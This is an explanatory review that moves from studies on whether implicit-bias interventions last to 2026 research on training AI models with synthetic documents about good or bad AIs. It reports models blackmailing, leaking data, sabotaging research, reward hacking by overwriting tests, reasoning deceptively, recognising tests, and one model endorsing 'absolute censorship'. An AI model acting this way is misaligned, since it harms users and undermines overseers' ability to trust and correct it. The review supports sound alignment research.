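| Plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| IAT practice with admired Black and hated white people | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
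| Dodgeball with Black teammates against white cheats | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Black friends and white enemies after a nuclear war | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Reading and writing in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pressing a key when a Black face appears with a good word | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Memorising words paired with Black and white faces | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Sham: instructions for faking the IAT | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

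All nine interventions lowered scores immediately, but none had a reliable effect in the second session. Because they ran so many tests, Lai and colleagues had decided to call a result significant only if chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time. The plan to think "good" came closest to a lasting effect but missed that threshold, and they considered it a probable false positive.

The intervention most similar to Dasgupta and Greenwald's quiz was the IAT practice, in which participants repeatedly sorted people like Oprah Winfrey with good words and people like Adolf Hitler with bad ones. Its effect fell from 0.40 to 0.04, so this version did not reproduce the 24-hour persistence that Dasgupta and Greenwald had reported.

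Students who came back sooner showed no more benefit than those who came back later, which suggests that the study did not miss a slower decline by leaving too long a gap between sessions. Lai and colleagues concluded that the effects had mostly disappeared within about a day.

The eight real interventions had an average effect of 0.35 at first and 0.06 after the delay. Small lasting effects are still possible, because the confidence intervals after the delay reach up to 0.18 for the story of the attack, about a third of its immediate effect, and 0.21 for the dodgeball game, more than half of its immediate effect. The study is therefore strong evidence that the largest effects mostly faded, but weaker evidence that the smaller ones disappeared completely.

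In the larger experiment, most of the story's apparent lasting benefit came from practice with the IAT. Students who read the story averaged 0.58 before it, 0.27 straight after and 0.43 in the second session. Without a control group, about half the improvement would have seemed to last. But the control group's average also fell, from 0.58 to 0.48, and stayed there. People's IAT scores tend to shrink as they gain experience with the test.

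### The sham intervention

The sham was meant to change scores without changing attitudes. Participants learned how the IAT works, and the researchers then told them to slow down when "Black" and "bad" shared a key and speed up when "white" and "bad" did. The sham had by far the largest immediate effect in the 2016 study, 1.03. In the larger experiment, the average score fell from 0.55 to −0.16, a score that would normally indicate a slight preference for Black people. By the second session the average had risen to 0.46, almost the same as the control group's.

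Faking was much less effective in the 2014 contest, with an effect of 0.39. Lai and colleagues suggest that the students in the later study, who were earning course credit, followed the instructions more closely than the online volunteers in the contest.

IAT scores can therefore drop sharply without any change in the underlying associations. Several of the real interventions also told people how to approach the test. Readers of the attack story were told to keep it in mind during the IAT, and those who wrote about multiculturalism were told to think "Black = good" while sorting. The dodgeball players were supposed to do much the same. These participants may have followed a rule for a few minutes and then stopped, as the fakers presumably did.

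The spread of the scores suggests that the real interventions did not work mainly by getting people to fake. In the larger experiment, the standard deviation was 0.74 after the sham and 0.40 in the control group, which makes sense if some students manipulated their timing and others ignored the instructions. After the real interventions it was between 0.40 and 0.45, so not many people can have been slowing down dramatically on purpose. But if many people thought "good" whenever they saw a Black face, that could lower the average without widening the spread much.

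Lai and colleagues propose two ways to investigate further. Researchers could use several implicit tests at once, since a trick that works on one may not work on another. They could also use mathematical models designed to separate the associations behind a person's answers from other influences, such as the effort to control a response.

### Evidence from the wider field

These interventions are fairly typical of prejudice research. In *Prejudice Reduction: Progress and Challenges* (2021), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Roni Porat, Chelsey Clark and Donald Green reviewed 418 experiments from 309 papers and manuscripts from 2007 to 2019. They classed 76% of the experiments as tests of "light touch" interventions, which are brief and cheap, with unclear long-term effects.

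Paluck and colleagues also found that larger studies tended to report smaller effects, which they consider a troubling sign that published results exaggerate how well the interventions work. A study's size should not by itself change how well an intervention works. But if small studies are published mainly when they find large effects, their published effects will be too big, as may have happened with the first quiz experiment.

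The same pattern could have an innocent explanation if smaller studies test stronger methods. Researchers can give an elaborate intervention to 50 people but may have to settle for a short online exercise with 5,000. This can't be the whole explanation, because the quiz's effect shrank in large studies even when researchers kept the procedure almost identical.

Follow-up tests are even rarer in research on implicit attitudes. Lai and colleagues cite an early version of a meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and others, which found 585 experiments on changing implicit associations. Only 22 of them, fewer than 4%, had tested people beyond a single session. Nine of those found a lasting change, seven did not, and six had mixed results. These results can't show how often such changes last, because the studies are so few and successful ones are usually easier to publish.

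*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. It found that many procedures can change implicit measures, but the effects are often weak, with d below 0.30. As in the contest, procedures that directly linked a group with new ideas or gave people a goal had larger effects than those that tried to put people in a particular mood.

### Why the effects fade

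One explanation is that people have stable individual associations, built up over years, which a five-minute exercise masks only briefly. A person's score would then drop after the exercise and later return to its earlier level, much as an extinguished fear can return after a delay.

Research on children gives some reason to think that an implicit racial preference might well survive a counter-stereotypical story, such as one about a kidnapping. Lai and colleagues cite studies in which white children as young as three already showed an implicit preference for white people, and the preference stayed much the same as they grew older.

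If the old associations had returned, each student in the 2016 study should have gone back to roughly their own earlier score, but they did not. In the larger experiment, students' scores before the intervention and in the second session had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position. The earlier scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in the later ones. By contrast, the attitudes that students reported at the end of the first session and again in the second had a correlation of 0.86.

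By contrast, Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg had already argued in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) that implicit bias mostly reflects how easily a stereotype comes to mind at a given moment, and that this depends heavily on a person's surroundings. Someone may respond differently just after watching a crime report than after an hour with friends. These influences vary from person to person and from day to day, but they tend to average out across a community. A city or university can therefore have a steady average score even if its members' scores keep changing.

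In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* (2019), Vuletich and Payne tested this idea by reanalysing the larger of the two 2016 experiments, with data from 4,842 students. They found that individual students' scores fluctuated mostly at random instead of returning to their earlier levels, but each campus's average did return to its earlier level. Campuses with signs of structural inequality, such as Confederate monuments and few faculty members from minority groups, tended to have higher average bias.

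On the environmental account, the interventions had short-lived effects because they only briefly changed what was on people's minds. The students then returned to the same campus, news and acquaintances, which brought the old associations back to mind. The effects of a better exercise would probably fade in the same way, while the effects of changing people's surroundings might last as long as the new surroundings did.

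The main problem with this account is that an imprecise test would produce much the same results. Suppose each student's association never changed, but the IAT added a large random error each time. Individual scores would vary widely between tests, but the errors would nearly cancel out in a campus average. With about 300 students per campus and a standard deviation of about 0.4, chance would move an average by only about 0.02 from one test to the next. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers make this objection in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020), arguing that implicit bias is probably a property of individuals that psychologists measure badly.

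If associations never changed, the correlation between two sessions would equal the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A correlation of 0.25 would then mean that three-quarters of the variation was error. That is a lot, but Lai and colleagues used a shortened IAT with two different sets of words and pictures, and they note that earlier research had found stronger correlations. A combination of error and real fluctuation seems more likely than either alone.

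Lai and colleagues found no reliable difference in IAT scores between campuses by the strict standard they had set. With only 17 universities, a few unusual ones could create or hide a relationship between scores and monuments or faculty diversity. Even a real relationship might have another cause. If people with stronger preferences are more likely to attend certain universities, those campuses will have higher average scores whether or not anything on campus affects students.

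Evidence from national trends is mixed. Kurdi and colleagues cite research showing that implicit preferences for white people have declined considerably in the United States, while Black people have become more prominent in the media and are portrayed less negatively. That fits the environmental account, but people's stable associations could also have changed gradually over the same period. Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek found in 2010 that implicit racial attitudes had barely changed during Barack Obama's presidential campaign and early presidency, even though millions of people had encountered a prominent counter-example almost daily for many months. Defenders of the environmental account can reply that one man was a small part of what Americans saw and heard about race.

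Lai and colleagues also consider whether the interventions were too short or need repeating at intervals, as studying for an exam does, and whether adults are less open to change than children. They add that a reminder just before the second test might have revived the effect, which would mean that the students had learned something that did not come to mind two days later. At the time, they knew of no systematic tests of repetition or reminders with implicit measures.

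Two kinds of study could help decide between the stable-association and environmental explanations. Researchers could give each person many IATs over several weeks and average the scores, which would remove most of the random error. If people in the same surroundings still had clearly different averages, and those differences lasted, stable associations would be the better explanation. Researchers could also follow people who move, such as students who transfer between universities. If the environmental explanation is right, the students' scores should shift towards the average of their new campus, even without an exercise.

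## What synthetic positive text about AI changes in a model

A developer has far more control over a model's training data than a psychologist has over a volunteer's surroundings. The developer can add millions of documents about well-behaved AIs, choose when in training to add them, and compare the result with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Several teams did this in 2026, and some of the effects they measured immediately after the training were very large.

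### Seven million documents about good AIs

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the material about AI in the training data.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 scenarios based on articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each scenario offers two actions. One is what the developers would want, and the other would help an AI with almost any goal, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The tested model answers with a single letter. Each question appears in eight formats, half of them with the options reversed, and the score is the average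 percentage of misaligned choices.

For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team had other language models write documents in which an AI faces a similar situation. The AI behaves well in about 2,800 documents per question, or some 7.5 million in total, and badly in nearly as many others. The documents include research papers, news stories, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the other option. The team generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so those questions show whether the effect extends to topics the documents did not cover.

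The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text when the team used them throughout. Other versions of the model were trained on them only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. For one more version, the team removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the original documents, from the training text. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

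| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Bad AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| Bad AIs added in an extra stage | 74% | 68% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Good AIs added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% |
| Good AIs added in an extra stage | 1% | 1% |

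A model that guesses between two options will make the misaligned choice half the time. If it guessed on nine questions in ten and chose the aligned option on the rest, it would score 45%, the same as the model trained on ordinary web text. The web-text model also had the strongest tendency to favour the option in one position, whichever action it described. A model this small may have barely understood many of the questions, so its score is weak evidence that web text gives a model bad dispositions. But guessing can't explain a score of 9% or 74%. The synthetic documents clearly changed the model's choices, and could do so in either direction.

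Bad examples can carry over to new topics. When bad documents were added late in training, misaligned choices on the textbook questions rose from 40% to 60% or more. Bad documents spread throughout training had a surprisingly small effect overall, and none on the textbook questions.

Adding good documents also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the AIs in their good documents often consider the harmful action before rejecting it. A model that has read almost nothing about AI has never read about an AI making that choice. In a discussion of an early version of the paper, they said they did not expect to recommend filtering, partly because a model that knew nothing about misalignment would be less useful for research on it.

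### How far the effect reaches

The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model did more than memorise the right answers to particular scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and both concern the standard worries of AI safety researchers. One reader of the early version guessed that much of the effect came from how similar the documents were to the test.

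An experiment with fiction gives this guess some support. Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents in midtraining with 5,219 stories based on public-domain books, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices far less, even though they contained more text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from such a story to a decision about its own shutdown. Testing documents that describe AI behaviour as densely as the scenario documents, but in unrelated situations, would help separate the effect of density from the effect of similarity.

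The effect on the model's general character was small. The versions scored similarly on a multiple-choice test of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the version with good documents gave fewer answers that indicated manipulativeness or psychopathy than the one trained on ordinary text.

Training on the good documents somewhat reduced the models' ability. After post-training, the average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the model trained on ordinary text, 45% for the model given good documents throughout training, and 47% for the two models given them late. Some individual scores fell further. On easy science questions, the score dropped from 85% to 74% when the good documents were used throughout training, and to 83% when they were added late.

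Some of these differences may be noise. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so the team trained each version only once. Testing with eight question formats measures how much the score depends on wording, but not how much it would change if the team repeated the training with a different random seed. The test is also simple. The model reads a one-paragraph scenario and chooses a letter, which is closer to filling in a questionnaire than to acting. Models of this size cannot manage the long tasks with tools in which larger ones have misbehaved.

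### Early or late

In this experiment, positive documents had the largest immediate effect when they were added last. The version trained on them only in midtraining received about a tenth as many as the version trained on them throughout, yet it made slightly fewer misaligned choices. This is convenient for developers because midtraining takes little compute to repeat. The advantage of adding the documents late was less clear after post-training.

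One possible reason is that recent training text has more influence, but this doesn't explain everything. The model that saw bad documents from the start made many fewer misaligned choices after the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though it still saw bad documents at the same rate. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a clear advantage for starting early. They wrote a set of values for an AI assistant and had a language model add comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments, which average only 53 tokens, are written as the future assistant's first-person reflections on the preceding text. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both then had the same supervised fine-tuning.

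The team tested the models on moral dilemmas in which one option was risky, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial so that patients could keep taking the drug. In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, early comments reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late ones. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers.

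Scale can't explain why the two teams disagree, because Tice and colleagues used a larger model and just as much text. The difference may lie in what the models had to learn. The scenario documents describe AIs in situations much like those in the test, so late exposure may be enough to teach the expected answer. Minder and colleagues' comments apply general values to ordinary web pages, and the dilemmas in their test were unlike anything in the training. A model might need longer exposure to learn values it can apply to unfamiliar cases. But Minder and colleagues caution that their results come from one configuration and one random seed, and the advantage depended on fine-tuning that matched the style of the comments.

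### Stories and a constitution

Anthropic's experiments used larger commercial models and tests in which the model had to act. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaved in "honeypot" scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A language model wrote the stories after being shown the constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. After the same generic chat training, the model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less than a model that had not been trained on them.

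Fiction can therefore work, despite the poor results with *Huckleberry Finn*. Anthropic's model was far more capable, which may have helped it apply the stories to new situations. The stories also differed. Anthropic's prompt asked for an AI that embodies the constitution, while the AIs in Tice and colleagues' fiction were often not the main characters.

Kutasov and colleagues then added documents about the constitution itself. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It wrote documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. Its instructions were to make some documents neutral or critical of the constitution, as some real web text would be, but never to show Claude misbehaving. A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate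 from 65% to 19%.

Blackmail fell further with more text. A mixture of over 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. The smaller sets were slightly different mixtures, not random samples of the largest one, so differences in content may explain some of the trend.

The team also wrote about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary conversations with users, in which an AI shows good psychological health. Its inner monologue might show it setting a boundary, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the earlier material reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A rate of 20% would fall to between 7% and 15%. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure that the focus on psychological health mattered, since any stories about kind and ethical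 AIs might have worked as well. Equally long stories about kind AIs without the inner monologue would test this.

Another experiment compared training on documents with training on chats made from them. In each chat, a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Training on the documents led to better recall of the constitution and less fabrication about it, but had only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about values.

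Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a base model readily learns new facts from documents because it has already learned most of its facts that way. If it is trained on conversations instead, it might learn that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about its values.

A model could also memorise the constitution without becoming more inclined to follow it. Kutasov and colleagues think memorisation is not the main effect, because the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to answer open-ended questions better and to blackmail less. But these models had trained on different mixtures and amounts of text, and a larger set of documents could improve both memory and behaviour without one causing the other.

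### Knowing a trait and showing it

A model's knowledge did not match its behaviour in an experiment that Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published in June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports the experiment, which used the commercial model Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers listed the traits they wanted the model to have. They generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a Gemini with those traits, and then chat examples in which Gemini showed them. They trained some models on the documents, some on the chat examples and some on both.

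The researchers chose four tests that differed from the training:

- The model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get it to endorse a delusion.
- The model is under pressure to meet a performance target and could do so by breaking a rule.
- The model handles email and could leak information when someone threatens its goals or its autonomy.
- Another model spends five turns trying to make it violate a particular trait, changing tactics as it goes.

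The chat examples improved behaviour on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the benefit from the chat examples. Models trained on documents also knew the intended traits much better, naming far more of them than models trained only on chat when asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" But the early document-trained models that could name the traits did not reliably show them in conversation, so testing only their knowledge would have overstated how well the training had worked.

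The team also spent many weeks without positive results, and the training often damaged the model's abilities. This damage can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model that can no longer send email won't leak information that way. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help.

Repetitive documents were another problem. In many early ones, a character criticised Gemini and then realised that the model had been right all along, which the researchers think taught a muddled lesson. Some chat examples caused similar trouble. They were meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but it learned to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Google DeepMind did not test most of its fixes one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

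Constitution-based midtraining has had mixed results elsewhere too. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) reports that *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho et al., 2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure or deal with conflict after supervised fine-tuning. Developers would most want the method to work in these cases, because behaving well is harder under pressure.

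### Compassion for animals

Most of these experiments concern honesty, shutdown and other matters that post-training also covers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose concern for animal welfare, a value that post-training mostly neglects, which makes the effect of the training documents easier to isolate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 documents about animal welfare. The documents resemble institutional reports and policy papers, and they treat attention to welfare as a normal part of doing a job well, without telling anyone to care about animals.

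A second copy of the model was trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies took a 26-question test on topics such as farming, wildlife management and encounters with unfamiliar species. A language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as considering the animals' interests and suggesting practical ways to reduce harm. Refusing to discuss the subject earned a low score. The document-trained model scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

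The copy trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the other copy (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), because the documents were much longer and the other copy learned only from the answers, not the questions. The gap in scores may therefore be due more to the amount of training than to the format. Anthropic's comparison is better because it put the same content into both formats, and there the documents had a clear advantage only in teaching facts.

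The grading may also be biased, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared different models as writers, training on Flash-Lite's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. They attribute this to Flash-Lite writing better training material, but a grader that gave higher scores to answers in its own style would produce the same ranking. Nobody has yet checked Flash-Lite's grades against those of human experts.

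The documents never mentioned humans, yet models trained on them showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density. Power-seeking and willingness to accept correction did not change significantly, so the documents seem to have strengthened compassion without improving the models' behavior in general.

The advantage over question-and-answer training was short-lived. After 2,500 examples of ordinary fine-tuning, the document-trained model scored 47.9% and the question-and-answer model scored 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The effect may have faded so quickly because Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models.

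### A new picture of AIs or a prominent topic

One explanation for all these results is that the documents change how a model predicts AIs will behave. After training on thousands of accounts in which AIs accept being switched off, the model predicts that the AI it is playing will accept it too. Another explanation is that the documents only make AI safety a more prominent topic. The model then recognises more readily that a scenario is about an AI misbehaving, and it has already learned from other text which response people approve of.

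If documents change the model's expectations, documents about bad AIs should make it behave worse. If they only make the topic prominent, bad examples should help about as much as good ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is the source of the prominence explanation. In its chat tests, models trained on documents about either good or bad AIs behaved at least as well, after further training, as a model that had seen neither.

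Tice and colleagues' results from adding documents late in training support the explanation that the documents changed what the model expected of AIs. Good and bad documents covered the same scenarios, and so made the same topics prominent, but they moved the model's choices in opposite directions. Bad documents had only a weak effect when they were spread throughout training, which fits this explanation less well. They may have made the model expect worse of AIs while also making it better at recognising the approved answer, so that the two effects partly cancelled out.

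The effect of Anthropic's stories about psychological health is also hard to explain by prominence. Adding them made blackmail less common, even though many were about everyday conversations, which would hardly draw attention to blackmail or shutdown.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared two sets of documents promoting animal welfare. The first set stated that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals, while the second did not mention AI. The first set made the model noticeably more compassionate than the second did. Since both sets had the same topic, the difference probably came from what the model learned about AIs from the first set.

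Baines and colleagues tested the question in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They midtrained one group of models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out work fairly, and another group on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, one model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the corresponding model trained on the profit documents chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. Since the later examples were identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

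In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found much the same with more realistic values. They trained models on documents about different specifications, which are statements of how a developer wants a model to behave. The same fine-tuning then led the models to adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

These experiments show that content matters, but they don't completely rule out the possibility that training only changed which rule each model retrieved first. Each model may have applied the charter or profit simply because its training documents had made that rule prominent. Kurdi and colleagues faced a similar problem with people, who might simply have had a rule in mind during the test. Such a rule can fade from a person's mind within a day, but a rule that training has made prominent in a model will stay prominent until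 someone trains the model again or a prompt makes another rule more prominent.

OpenAI mentions that the documents might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested. The model would then behave well in tests without being any more trustworthy elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team checked that its five-turn conversations were realistic, which should make them harder to recognise as tests, but a scenario that offers an AI an obvious chance to commit blackmail still gives a capable model plenty of clues that it is a test.

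A third set of documents would help separate the effect of changed expectations from that of prominence. They would present the same dilemmas as Tice and colleagues' documents and discuss both options at the same length, but end before the AI decides. If prominence explains the improvement in a model's behaviour, these documents should improve it about as much as those in which the AI chooses well. If changed expectations explain it, they should improve it much less.

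## Whether the change survives further training

Developers usually post-train a model between midtraining and release, and customers may later adapt it with their own data. In people, the effects of counter-stereotypical examples mostly disappeared within about a day, although nobody tried to undo them. But positive text about AI can lose its effect on a model only if later training removes that effect or covers it up.

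### Why a model might spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further fine-tuning tends to undo the good behaviour a model has been trained into and return the model to what it learned in pretraining. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing files. The better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token given a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one given 1/8 takes 3. Training a model to predict text minimises this number of bits, so a model that has learned a dataset well also compresses it well. If the model later forgets some of what it learned, it needs more bits per token.

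Suppose one model has to compress three datasets at once. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is a much smaller set of alignment data, and D₃ is a still smaller set that represents later fine-tuning. The model's size is limited, so it can't record every pattern exactly. It learns the probabilities of the pooled data, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Pretraining text makes up nearly all of the pool, so the best compromise stays close to it, and any disturbance mostly worsens how well the model compresses the alignment data.

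To state the result, let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, adjusted so that the two are comparable. Let k = |D₁| / |D₂| be the size of the pretraining text relative to the alignment data, and let l = |D₃| / |D₂| be the relative size of the later fine-tuning. When k is much larger than 1 and l is much smaller than 1, Ji and colleagues derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

with both rates of change positive. The symbol Θ means that the two sides have the same order of magnitude. As the later fine-tuning grows, the model gets worse at both datasets, but it gets worse at the alignment data roughly k times as fast.

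For example, suppose a model is trained on a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion tokens of alignment data, so k is 1,000. A customer then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, so l is 0.01. If this raises the model's loss on the pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, which nobody would notice, its loss on the alignment data should rise by around 0.1 bits per token. Over a 100-token reply, that adds up to 10 bits, which makes the reply the developers wanted about a thousand times less likely.

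Multiplying each loss by the size of its dataset gives the same number, 100 million bits. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiff spring stretches much less than the weak one.

The theorem describes a model that learns all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and recent data often has more influence than its share of the total would suggest. The theorem also leaves unclear which spring represents positive text about AI. Tice and colleagues mixed about 5.5 billion tokens of such text into 550 billion tokens of other text. Its effect should last if it counts as part of the pretraining data, which is the stiff spring, but should be among the first to disappear if it counts as a small dataset of its own.

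Ji and colleagues also ran experiments in which they fine-tuned three open base models and saved copies at successive points in the training. They then trained each earlier copy on a later copy's replies, and each later copy on an earlier copy's replies. Training later copies on earlier copies' replies produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Part of the difference may be unrelated to elasticity, because loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable replies.

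In a second set of experiments, models were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is good evidence that a model can quickly lose the effects of recent training when it is trained on the opposite behaviour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't aim to reverse earlier training.

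Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning is shallow. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that it often put a thin "wrapper" over an ability without removing it, so a little more training could bring the ability back. The same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that even harmless fine-tuning data could weaken a chatbot's refusals. Researchers have since found that the effect depends heavily on the data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a model is most likely to revert when trained on examples whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. In one case, Tice and colleagues found that a large amount of harmless fine-tuning changed almost nothing.

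### After ordinary post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every version of their model the same post-training. They then asked the article-based questions again, with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good documents throughout its training.

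The documents' effect survived a great deal of later training, including about 4 billion tokens in the supervised stage alone, but it weakened, especially in the model that had seen the documents last. Without the system prompt, misaligned choices rose from 9% to about 13% in the version trained on good documents throughout, and from 1% to about 15% in the version that saw them only in a short extra stage at the end. With one training run per version, the final two-point gap between them means little, but the jump from 1% to 15% suggests that the extra effect of adding documents late was the least durable.

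Tice and colleagues think the scores rose because the safety examples in their post-training covered different problems from the test. Those examples mostly taught the model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception, power-seeking and the like.

Documents depicting bad behaviour had a less consistent effect. When the team had added them throughout training, the post-trained model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text, but the harm persisted if they had been added late. Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model early on many examples of bad behaviour makes it represent that behaviour more clearly, which gives post-training a better target. If so, a disposition's survival would depend partly on whether later training can single it out, as well as on how strongly earlier training taught it.

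The team then tested elasticity directly by fine-tuning the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, with no safety content. All the models stayed close to their post-training scores.

This result is less informative for the model trained on good documents, which was already well behaved at the end of pretraining and would have stayed so even if it had reverted. The model trained on ordinary web text is a better test because post-training had improved its score. Elasticity predicts that this improvement should fade, but it didn't. One reason may be that the fine-tuning data used the same multiple-choice questions the models had already seen in midtraining, and familiar answers are the least likely to make a model revert.

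The good documents gave no protection against a more harmful kind of fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. All the models developed it, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on the good documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

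A year earlier, Anthropic had found that some effects lasted and others disappeared. For *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), its researchers wrote two sets of synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Claude often reward hacks in one set and never does in the other. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

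After training models on the documents, the researchers applied a toy form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. Models trained on the first set then flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check their code. More realistic post-training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, eliminated the deceptive reasoning and the overwriting, but these models still hacked slightly more often than others and reasoned more about maximising reward. Post-training apparently worked best on the conspicuous behaviour, although we can't tell from the rates alone whether it removed the underlying tendency or only masked it.

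### Reinforcement learning in two laboratories

Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026 with documents about Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the Haiku class, the smallest size of Claude:

- one with generic chat and task training, and no documents
- one with constitution documents and the same generic training
- one with constitution documents and high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
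- one with constitution documents and examples of Claude answering questions about its own values

They then put all four through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmlessness, and tested them repeatedly during training. The tests covered blackmail and similar scenarios, the content of the constitution, and a broad automated check for misbehaviour. The version without documents improved, but the versions with documents continued to do better. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

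This training rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents described, so a model that kept its lead here might still lose it if training rewarded different conduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it. They also report that reinforcement learning improved the model's recall of the constitution without improving its answers to open-ended questions about values, and they can't fully explain why.

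OpenAI ran its experiment without that support. It took a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, about 340 million tokens. A second copy received the same number of bad documents, and a third received neither. All three then learned to reason through supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect. The three models ended up about equally capable.

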